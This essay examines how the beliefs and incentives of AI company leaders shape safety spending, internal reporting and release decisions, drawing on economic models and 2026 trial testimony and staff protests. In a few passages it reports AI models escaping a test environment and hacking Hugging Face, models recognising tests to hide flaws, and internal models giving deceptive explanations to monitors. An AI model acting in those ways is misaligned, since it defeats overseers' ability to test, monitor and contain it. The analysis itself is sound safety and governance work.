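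Suppose people who are merely stubborn outnumber well-informed people nine to one, and that the well informed back the right approach 80 percent of the time and the stubborn 50 percent. Then about 15 percent of the winners will be well informed, compared with 10 percent of everyone who tried. Winning is evidence of good judgment, but most winners in this case would still be stubborn people who got lucky.

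OpenAI also abandoned some of its bets. By 2021 it had disbanded its robotics team, which had trained a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its success with language models therefore owes something to its willingness to drop other plans, which a very resolute leader would find hard to do. To learn whether conviction helped, researchers would need a list of everyone who raised money for ambitious AI research in, say, 2016, and a record of how sure each one was at the time.

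### Better for whom?

An "effective" leader can be one who made the company more valuable, or one who made the people its products affect better off. Innovation can achieve one without the other. A self-driving car company that innovates faster could prevent thousands of road deaths or put unsafe cars on the road sooner. In a study that counts patents, a better method of exploiting software flaws counts the same as a better method of finding them so that owners can fix them.

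A leader's conviction could make an AI company safer if the leader is convinced that safety work is necessary. Like the engineer choosing between two designs, a safety researcher has more reason to spend years on a difficult technique if she is sure the company will use it. A leader equally convinced that safety work is unnecessary would discourage her, and she might leave.

Harm to outsiders also changes how stubborn a leader should be. Suppose that, in the Bolton model's numerical example, a plan that doesn't fit the facts also hurts people outside the company, who gain nothing from its staff being well coordinated. Once this harm exceeds about one-sixth of the company's own loss from the poor fit, even a calibrated leader who serves only the company changes course too little for society as a whole. Society would be better off with a leader who underrated the first impression, but the company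 would still do best with one who overrated it by 12.5 percent.

Some evidence suggests that overconfident leaders pay less attention to people outside their companies. The World Economic Forum's *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (2016) reports that such leaders invest less in social responsibility, although this is a broad category that includes employee benefits and support for women on boards. The article also cites research suggesting that they take greater risks, buy less insurance and are more likely to bankrupt their companies. Shareholders with money in many companies can absorb one bankruptcy, but someone injured by an underinsured company may never collect the damages it owes.

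## What do leaders and boards fail to hear?

A chief executive depends on staff to report how a model behaved in testing, and directors get most of their information from the chief executive. A warning may pass through several people before it reaches the board, and each may have reasons to soften, delay or withhold it.

### Saying what the boss believes

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained why employees shade their reports toward the boss's opinion. When nobody can check an employee's findings directly, the boss can judge them only by comparing them with their own rough impression. This works because an employee who has done the research will usually come closer to the truth, and so to the boss's impression, than one who has guessed. But it also rewards employees for working out what the boss thinks and reporting it.

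For example, suppose a safety analyst's tests put the chance of a serious incident at 10 percent, while office gossip suggests that the chief executive would say 2 percent. If the tests, the chief executive's impression and the gossip have independent errors of the same typical size, and the analyst has no other information, the analyst's best estimate of the true risk is about 7.3 percent. But an analyst who is paid for agreeing with the chief executive will report about 4.7 percent, which is the analyst's best guess of the chief executive's own figure. The chief executive can't correct for this without knowing what gossip the analyst heard, and may even become more confident after apparently finding an independent expert who roughly agrees.

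An analyst who didn't know the chief executive's views would have reported 10 percent, because the test result would have been the best guide to both the true risk and the chief executive's impression of it. Leaders who describe their beliefs in interviews, as most heads of AI companies do, therefore make it harder to get honest reports.

The company could pay the analyst the same amount whatever the report said. That would remove the incentive to flatter, but also one of the incentives to run the tests carefully. Prendergast shows that companies have to trade honesty against effort. A company can avoid this tradeoff when it can soon check whether a report was right, because it can then pay for accuracy. This works for a report on whether a model writes working code, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of losing control of a future model, so safety estimates are especially vulnerable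 to flattery.

The theory predicts that estimates within a company will cluster around the leader's, so agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies could overestimate danger as well as underestimate it. If a chief executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, as Dario Amodei did, staff have a reason to report more danger than they see.

### Bad news that doesn't travel

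Some warnings never reach leaders, even in softened form. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with the history of industrial disasters and find several of the same conditions across the technology industry, including cultures of "no bad news", constant rushing and the concealment of risks. They point out that people often see safety work as adding cost and delaying projects, which gives a manager a reason to keep quiet about a problem and hope to fix it before anyone asks.

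The chance that a warning gets lost grows with each manager it has to go through, even when most people are conscientious. If there are four managers and each passes the warning on 80 percent of the time, it reaches the chief executive only about 41 percent of the time.

People in different departments can also each know part of a warning that nobody puts together. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organization never acted on that knowledge. Kroll and colleagues add that engineers often multiply the failure rates of separate parts and then ignore the tiny result.

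Suppose three teams at an AI company each run a check that misses a dangerous flaw 5 percent of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the flaw only once in 8,000 cases. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the model can recognize the tests and hide the flaw, all three miss it at least once in 100 cases, about 80 times as often. Each team could report its error rate accurately, and the chief executive would still underestimate the risk by multiplying the rates together.

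Disasters are a biased sample because inquiries don't examine companies that had the same bad habits but avoided disaster. The cases therefore show how organizations lose warnings, but not how often this leads to harm. Kroll and colleagues reject the question of extinction from hypothetical future AI and focus on systems already in use, so they would probably not endorse every use of their argument.

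### Ignoring the signs together

People may also prefer not to know. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou showed how a whole group can ignore a warning and all suffer as a result, even though each person is making the best choice they can in the situation.

In a simple example, ten executives each run one part of a project, and all of them see signs that it will end badly. Each executive who carries on adds one unit to every executive's loss, including their own. Executives also worry about the losses they expect, and for each unit expected, the worry is as bad as losing another half a unit. An executive can either accept what the signs mean and stop, or explain them away, carry on and not worry.

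If the other nine executives face the facts, the tenth is better off facing them too, because doing so loses nothing and carrying on loses 1.

If the other nine carry on, however, an executive who stops still loses 9 because of them and another 4.5 from worry, or 13.5 in total. An executive who joins them loses 10 and has no worry. The executive is therefore better off explaining the signs away, although doing so makes the outcome worse for everyone.

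With these numbers, denial becomes attractive once three colleagues are in denial. So the same ten people with the same evidence could either all stop and lose nothing, or all carry on and lose 10 each. Bénabou calls the second outcome "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Denial spreads in this way only if it hurts other people. If colleagues' false hopes made them work harder at something useful, everyone else would have better prospects and find the facts easier to face. The example also assumes that denial is complete and takes no effort. Bénabou allows for the effort, and for people who half know that they avoid bad news and are therefore less reassured when they hear none.

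The model helps explain why groups resent people who bring bad news. Making one executive face the facts while the other nine carry on leaves that executive 3.5 units worse off. But if eight or more face the facts at once, none of them gains by going back to denial, and the others do better by joining them. A public statement with many signatures could therefore change behavior even if every signer already had private doubts.

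Denial is more plausible about narrow questions, such as whether a particular safety technique works or whether a promised launch date is realistic, than about the danger of human extinction. The theory seems to fit extinction well in one respect, because AI researchers can't escape it by resigning, whereas employees of a failing shop can find another job. But many people at AI companies talk openly about the danger and carry on anyway, which doesn't look much like denial. They may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

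### How a company comes to think alike

Leaders can miss safety concerns without silencing anyone, because the people who hold them may not join the company or may leave. An OpenAI researcher said in an online discussion that many people who worry about existential risk refuse to work there, and that those who do join often find it stressful and leave. According to the researcher, most of those who left felt sidelined or unhappy. The researcher knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and called the circumstances complicated. This is the view of one person who stayed at the company.

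The researcher also said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. Growth like that can quickly change the outlook of a company's staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are seriously worried about catastrophe, and it doubles in size every year. Only a tenth of the people it hires are worried, and each year 25 percent of the worried employees leave, compared with 10 percent of the rest. After two years the number of worried employees has risen from 300 to about 480, but their share of the staff has fallen from 30 percent to about 12 percent.

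If worried employees left no faster than anyone else, their share would still fall to about 14 percent. In a company growing this fast, that share depends much more on the views of applicants than on who quits, although resignations get more press coverage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. It is striking that so many gave up such jobs, but they are too few to change the average opinion at companies with thousands of employees.

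When a company loses a whole team, it may lose the people whose job was to look for a certain kind of problem. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who signed the letter calling for Altman's return, testified that OpenAI had two teams working on long-term safety when she arrived in 2021 and later eliminated both. About half of her own team left instead of taking another job at the company, according to the Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms.

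Leaders also appoint people like themselves. Guenzel and Malmendier cite a 2018 estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. If the estimate refers to odds, as such figures often do, a 20 percent chance of an overconfident appointment would rise to 64 percent. The finance chief often has to tell the chief executive that the company can't afford a plan. If both overrate the company's prospects, the directors may mistake their agreement for an independent second opinion.

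Rising share prices may have made both executives look overconfident, which would make the estimate too high. Other studies of option holdings have the same problem. There is even less evidence about the people who appoint chief executives. Guenzel and Malmendier found many anecdotes about directors favoring candidates who share their views, but no convincing statistical evidence.

The head of safety at an AI developer is the equivalent of the cautious finance chief. OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, and Altman said this would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A leader who wanted only agreement would probably not have recruited from the rival best known for its concern about safety. But the appointment alone doesn't show how much weight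 Altman gives Scandinaro's advice.

### What witnesses said under oath

Witnesses in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI said under oath that senior people lacked correct information about whether a product had been reviewed, or even whether the company was about to release it.

Mira Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. If her account is right, the problem arose before the review, and even the best board can't find a flaw in a model that nobody sends to it.

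Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a similar account. She said he had dishonestly claimed that OpenAI's legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, didn't need a safety review before its launch in India. She also said that dishonesty had spread from Altman to other leaders and caused a crisis every few months.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed the former colleagues, including Murati and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He insisted that miscommunication and a breakdown in trust led to his dismissal. When Molo asked if he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon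 Musk's accusations* (2026).

This reply is too general to show what the lawyers told him. One possible innocent explanation is that a lawyer said no law required a review, and Altman took this to mean that the model didn't need one. Murati didn't think he was telling the truth, but she was testifying about her own understanding of a conversation between other people.

Her account and McCauley's are also less independent than they seem. They are so similar that they may describe the same event. The memo that Ilya Sutskever sent the board used material from Murati, so McCauley may have learned about the problem from her, directly or indirectly. News reports disagree about which model was released in India, and TechCrunch says it was GPT-4. Molo separately raised complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI reviewed it, so witnesses or reporters may have confused two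 episodes.

Molo also questioned David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. That seems right as a principle, but an answer to a hypothetical question adds no evidence about what Altman did, and the jury never had to decide whether he had acted that way.

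Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

Miscommunication, Altman's general explanation, is more convincing for the ChatGPT launch than for the safety review. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, using a model similar to ones it already offered to developers, and few people there expected it to be a big hit. Managers who thought it was a minor release might honestly have seen no reason to tell the directors. But if managers tell the board only about launches they consider important, the board can't correct them when they misjudge one.

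In both the GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT cases, the board relied on the chief executive to tell it what it needed to know. It learned much of what it later held against Altman because Sutskever bypassed him and brought the board what McCauley described as "dozens of pages of examples". Directors can't count on a co-founder to bypass the chief executive in this way.

### Staff go public

Employees who think nobody inside the company is listening can speak to the public instead. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to CoinGeek's *OpenAI insiders accuse the company of prioritizing profits over safety*, the signers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April after "losing confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and four others who had recently quit the company. Among other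 things, the signers asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts. This would let a warning bypass both the chief executive and the managers who might not pass it on.

Many more people signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share code. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers, and KEYT later reported nearly 1,400. The signers warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it down.

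Some AI company leaders supported the petition, so it was not a revolt against executives who wouldn't listen. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Altman didn't sign, but he said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Because the companies supported the petition, employees who agreed with it took little risk by signing, and those who disagreed may have felt some pressure to sign. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of independent opinion, although it did let worried people see how many colleagues shared their concern.

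Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, is better evidence that people had been holding back. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times. "It's just public-facing now." Employees at several companies had been discussing their fears in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

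Connor Leahy directs the US branch of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation. He said people had kept quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist. Leahy has an interest in this explanation, but it fits the messages. After Coxon's posts, workers urged executives to pause development, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also warned publicly. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold companies to their safety promises. She encouraged employees who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

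But the leaders already knew about the general danger. Coxon said that executives expressed fear in private, and within days Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown and Altman had told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. So ignorance of the staff's fears can't explain why the companies had carried on until then. The testimony about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a much more specific matter, whether one model had been through one review. A chief executive can think that AI has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still not know that a team cut a test short.

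By November 2026 the arguments had become more specific. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about disagreements over whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to continue training them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Mint reported that several workers questioned how seriously management took safety.

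An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow or withhold releases even when this was costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These answers suggest that the objections reached management, but don't show whether they changed any decision. The anonymous sources also may not be typical of their colleagues.

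One concern in these reports closely resembles Prendergast's theory. Training rewards models for passing tests, and the most advanced internal models reportedly gave deceptive explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. If they did, information about a model can be distorted before any employee sees it, and an honest, well-run company could still send its board a misleading report.

### When leaders worry more than their staff

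Leaders at AI companies are sometimes more worried about safety than the experts who work for them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, as saying that in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said he was "a little surprised that more people" hadn't reacted as strongly as he had, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

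Leaders may worry more than their employees because they see more of the company's risks. If ten teams each find a different problem with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident, each team could reasonably think its own problem is minor, but a leader who reads all ten reports would see nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one incident. Senior people may also hear about unreleased models, security breaches and rivals' progress that most employees don't know about.

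Marks's observation could also reflect who gets promoted at a company whose founders were worried about safety. A company with less worried founders might show the opposite pattern. Even at Anthropic, senior staff have reasons to agree with a chief executive who publicly warns of disaster.

The OpenAI researcher quoted earlier thought that most employees have no strong beliefs about where the technology is going and care about their pay, their families and whether they like their colleagues, as people in other industries do. Field's small survey is consistent with this view. People in industry were more likely than safety researchers to think that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. If most employees are less worried than their leaders, a chief executive who followed average staff opinion would become less cautious.

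The people who speak out are not a random sample of the staff, and they may know only some of the facts. KEYT described Coxon as "relatively junior", though a junior tester may know more about a particular failure than anyone above them. A board should therefore treat a public resignation as a reason to ask specific questions, not as a measure of what the staff believe.

A board could get a better measure by asking the testers, the release review committee and the chief executive how likely one particular model, nearly ready for release, is to cause a serious incident. They would have to answer separately, before discussing it, and the testers' answers should be anonymous so that nobody gains by matching the boss. If the estimates fell at each step up the hierarchy, the board would have reason to suspect that warnings were not reaching the top. If they rose, the leaders might be seeing a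 danger that the individual teams had missed.

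## How should a belief about risk change safety spending and release decisions?

Even a leader who hears every warning has to decide how much to spend on safety and whether to release a product. Both decisions depend on how likely the leader thinks a disaster is, how much of the damage the company would pay for, and what its rivals are doing. A careless decision therefore doesn't always come from optimism.

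### How much to spend

Suppose an AI company's next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $100 billion. Every $1 billion spent on safety removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk, so most of the risk reduction comes from the early spending. After the company spends *s*, the chance of disaster is *p*·exp(−*s*/*c*), where *p* is the starting risk and *c*, here $1 billion, measures how expensive safety is.

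The company should stop spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. If a disaster would cost the company *L*, it reaches that point after spending *c*·ln(*pL*/*c*). In this case that is $2.3 billion, which leaves a 1 percent risk of disaster.

A leader who believes the risk is only *k* times its true size spends *c*·ln(*kpL*/*c*) instead. If *k* is a quarter, the leader spends $0.92 billion and leaves a 4 percent risk, but believes the remaining risk is 1 percent. The optimist and the calibrated leader could therefore both sincerely say they had reduced the risk to 1 percent.

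The total cost to the company, safety spending plus expected loss, is $3.3 billion under the calibrated leader and $4.9 billion under the optimist. A pessimist who thinks the risk is four times its true size spends $3.7 billion, for a total cost of $3.9 billion. So underestimating the risk by a factor of four wastes $1.6 billion, while overestimating it by the same factor wastes $0.6 billion. A leader who thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size or less spends nothing on safety.

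### Why low spending doesn't prove optimism

A leader can also spend nothing out of despair. Suppose a fatalist accepts that the risk is 10 percent but thinks it would take $10 billion, not $1 billion, to remove 63 percent of it. The first dollar would then prevent only a dollar of expected loss, so the fatalist would spend nothing. A leader who thought it would take $3 billion, however, would spend $3.6 billion, more than the calibrated leader. The harder a leader believes safety is, the more they spend, up to a point, after which spending falls.

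In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applied a similar curve to the whole United States. He usually found that the country should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP a year on reducing that risk. But in about a third of his simulations, as Gilson (2026) reports, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending hardly reduced it.

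Incentives can have the same effect as beliefs. The spending formula contains *k* and *L* only as a product, so halving the loss the company would bear changes spending exactly as much as halving its leader's estimate of the risk. A leader who knows the true risk but whose company would pay for only $25 billion of the damage also spends $0.92 billion.

| Leader | Safety spending | True risk left | Risk the leader thinks is left |
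| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated, company bears the full loss | $2.3 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Believes in a quarter of the risk | $0.92 billion | 4% | 1% |
| Thinks safety costs a quarter of what it does | $0.92 billion | 4% | 0.25% |
| Company bears a quarter of the loss | $0.92 billion | 4% | 4% |
| Thinks safety costs nine times what it does | $0.95 billion | 3.9% | 9% |

The last four leaders spend almost the same amount for different reasons. An outsider could tell them apart by their private estimates of the remaining risk, but not by their budgets alone. But the leader whose company bears little of the loss has good reason not to admit to leaving other people with a 4 percent risk.

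Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) draw the same distinction in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to explain why companies spend too little on safety. A company may have inaccurate information about its own product, or the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Better information would fix only the first problem.

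For a very large disaster, the gap between the company's losses and society's could be far wider than any plausible error in a leader's estimate of the risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, as American regulators do. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth 34,000 times the $100 billion that the company in the example stands to lose. It is hard to imagine a leader underestimating the risk by that factor. A leader who counted all those lives would spend $12.7 billion rather than $2.3 billion, if each extra billion kept removing the same share of the remaining risk.

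However, the head of an AI company would also die in a disaster that killed everyone, and presumably cares about other people. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, regard a company that cares only about profit as a worst case and don't think it plausibly describes real ones.

### Whether to release

Suppose a safety test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The test flags a new model, and two executives see the result.

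One executive initially thought that 2 percent of models like this were unsafe. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would flag 16 of the 20 unsafe ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so this executive now puts the risk at 16 in 114, or 14 percent. The other executive started at 20 percent. The test would then flag 160 of the 200 unsafe models and 80 of the 800 safe ones, so this executive now puts the risk at 67 percent. If the company delays any model with more than a 25 percent chance of being unsafe, only the more worried executive would delay this one.

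Both took the warning into account, and the optimist's estimate rose sevenfold. But anyone who starts below 4 percent will still be below 25 percent after one warning, so the test won't change their decision. A second warning from an independent test would raise the optimist's estimate to 57 percent. The increase should be smaller if the two tests tend to give the same false alarms.

The 25 percent limit is right if delaying a safe model costs the company $1 billion and releasing an unsafe one costs it $3 billion. If the company bore only half of that harm, its best limit would be 40 percent. An executive whose estimate of the risk rose from 5 to 30 percent after a warning would delay under the lower limit and release under the higher one, with the same beliefs. So neither a release after a warning nor a small safety budget is enough to show that a leader is optimistic.

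With these costs, it is again worse to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. If 20 percent of models really are unsafe, the test flags 24 of every 100, 16 of them unsafe. The optimist releases all 24 and causes $48 billion of harm, when delaying them would have cost $8 billion, for a net loss of $40 billion. If only 2 percent are unsafe, the pessimist spends $9.8 billion per 100 models on needless delays to prevent $4.8 billion of harm, for a net loss of $5 billion.

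### Short timelines can push either way

A leader who plans to spend $2.3 billion on safety before a dangerous system arrives will spend $0.23 billion a year if they expect the system in ten years and $1.15 billion a year if they expect it in two. On this reasoning, believing in the shorter timeline should increase the annual safety budget fivefold.

But research done in a hurry may not work as well. If two years is so short that removing 63 percent of the risk would cost $10 billion, the leader, like the fatalist, spends nothing. Similarly, in Jones's formula for the whole country, a nearer disaster justifies spending more each year because people would lose more of their remaining lives, but it also leaves fewer years in which to spend.

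Some safety work may need time more than money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that the chance of a safe system depends only on how long researchers have worked on it, with each year adding less than the one before. If each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk, ten years remove 89 percent of it and two years remove 36 percent. A leader who believed this and expected the system in two years would have little use for a bigger budget and would want a delay instead.

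Fear can also make people less willing to invest in the future. Tan cites 2025 work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who argue that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay for projects that would reduce the risk.

### Racing with accurate beliefs

The company considered so far has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which every team knows exactly how risky its choices are. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

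For example, suppose two teams have a maximum capability of 1, don't know how capable they are, and each think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by one point. Winning helps the team only if the AI turns out safe, so the gain is one point multiplied by the team's safety level. The loss is an extra point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when safety is 0.5, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster even though neither team has underestimated the risk.

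With *n* teams and a maximum capability of *μ*, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", meaning how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. If *μ* is 1 and teams think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), two teams run a 50 percent risk and five run an 80 percent risk. Two teams who thought a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster would run no risk. Knowing more about the race can increase the risk. If two teams with *e* = 1 can see each other's capabilities, their risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

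Optimism makes this race worse. If both teams believe the risk is four-fifths of its true size, the same reasoning gives a true risk of 75 percent. They take no precautions if they believe the risk is two-thirds of its true size, and every precaution if they believe it is twice its true size. So competition can cause great danger without any optimism, and can also magnify a small error in belief.

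Enmity depends partly on beliefs about other people. Someone who thinks a rival cares too little about safety, as Musk thought of Google's co-founder, will see the rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster and will take more risks to prevent it.

Companies could also reduce enmity without changing anyone's beliefs about the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give away part of its profits. If the two rivals who can see each other's capabilities promise half of any winnings to causes that both value as much as their own success, their enmity halves and the risk falls from 67 to 42 percent.

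### When developers disagree about safety

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who disagree about how much safety costs. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety. The researchers asked which developer's computing power an outside funder should subsidize.

Suppose only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster, and one developer wrongly thinks safety is very easy. Helping the more worried developer is then better if the disagreement is large enough. If the disagreement is smaller, helping the worried developer often makes a disaster more likely. If any developer can cause a disaster, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that helping the worried one is better.

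The researchers also considered developers who agree about how hard safety is but expect to lose different amounts in a disaster. In this case it is often safer to help the developer with less to lose, who is also less careful. Helping the more careful developer puts its rival behind, and the rival reduces safety to catch up. Helping the less careful developer makes it less likely to do this, and the careful one gives up less safety in response than its rival would have.

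These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, so they are not proofs. But they give a funder or government a reason to find out why a developer spends little on safety, because a subsidy that reduces risk when developers disagree about how hard safety is could increase risk when one of them has less to lose.

### Can a catastrophe be too big to matter?

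Tan goes furthest in arguing that beliefs about danger don't matter in a race. Two rivals might each be able to spend $50 billion to deploy a system that has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost each of them $1 trillion. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy earns $100 billion. Deploying first therefore loses $170 billion on average. But a company that waits while its rival deploys an equally risky system loses $200 billion on average, so going first is better.

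The catastrophe costs both companies the same amount whoever causes it, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison. Deploying first would be better by $30 billion even if the catastrophe cost $100 trillion. The chance of a catastrophe still matters a little, because a catastrophe would also destroy the prize. If that chance were above 50 percent, the companies would prefer not to go first.

Beliefs have a much larger effect once a leader thinks their own company is safer. Suppose a leader gives their own system a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the rival's a 30 percent chance. Waiting then loses $300 billion on average, so the advantage of going first rises from $30 billion to $130 billion. Tan calls the extra $100 billion a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the leader who fears AI most can have the most reason to hurry. If a leader overplaces their company,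 that mistake speeds up the race even when they are right about how bad a catastrophe would be.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, neither company would lose anything, which is much better than losing $170 billion. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that in that case, whether a pause can last depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk below 10 percent would break a pause that everyone else was keeping, while one who puts it above 10 percent would rather keep the pause, as long as the others could prove they were keeping it too.

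In response to a similar argument, Tan says that it applies before a race begins, but that once rivals are racing, each must expect the other to continue. This reply seems more convincing for the two countries in Tan's model than for companies in one country, whose government could stop them all at once.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a company acting alone. In their model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more companies join the race. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them, "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). But if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down as well.

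This gives chief executives who honestly fear AI another reason to keep building it, besides thinking that their own company is safer. It also makes a company's call for regulation weak evidence that it cares about the public, because it might want rules just to relieve the pressure from its rivals.

### What people do in a race

In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a race game online in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize.

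Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who always chose the unsafe option, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when it was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. A separate test of how much each player liked gambling didn't predict unsafe choices either.

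The rival's last move mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen the safe option, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Despite the paper's title, this result is fairly weak, because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, so both results need repeating.

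The experiment is good evidence against the idea that only reckless people behave recklessly in a race. It did not test the effect of optimism, because the researchers told players the risks. Researchers could test that effect by giving players different hints about the risk, asking them to estimate it before each choice, and checking whether those with lower estimates took more chances. Another limitation is that a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

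### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can also push companies toward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to its system to competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer system. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if it pays nothing for the accidents itself.

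The developer may still invest too little in safety. Suppose $20 million of safety work would save ten agencies $3 million each, but the developer could recover only half of the $30 million in savings by charging higher fees. It would lose $5 million by doing the work, even though the total savings exceed the cost.

In this market, an optimistic chief executive does less harm, because customers' experience of accidents affects the price whatever the executive believes. But Tsoy's model covers errors that are common enough to measure and leaves out catastrophes. Askell and colleagues also say that customers often can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, and won't pay extra for safety they can't see. So a leader's beliefs should matter most for rare and severe dangers, which customers have experienced least.

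### Telling beliefs from incentives

In the race models, leaders with accurate beliefs can still take terrible risks, so a dangerous industry doesn't prove that its leaders are optimistic. But beliefs about the size of a catastrophe stop mattering altogether only in Tan's simplest case, which requires a rival who will deploy an equally dangerous system whatever anyone else does. In a real race, a leader's beliefs about their rivals may matter as much as their beliefs about AI. A leader who wrongly thought that no rival would ever slow down could do as much harm as an optimist, even if they were pessimistic about AI.

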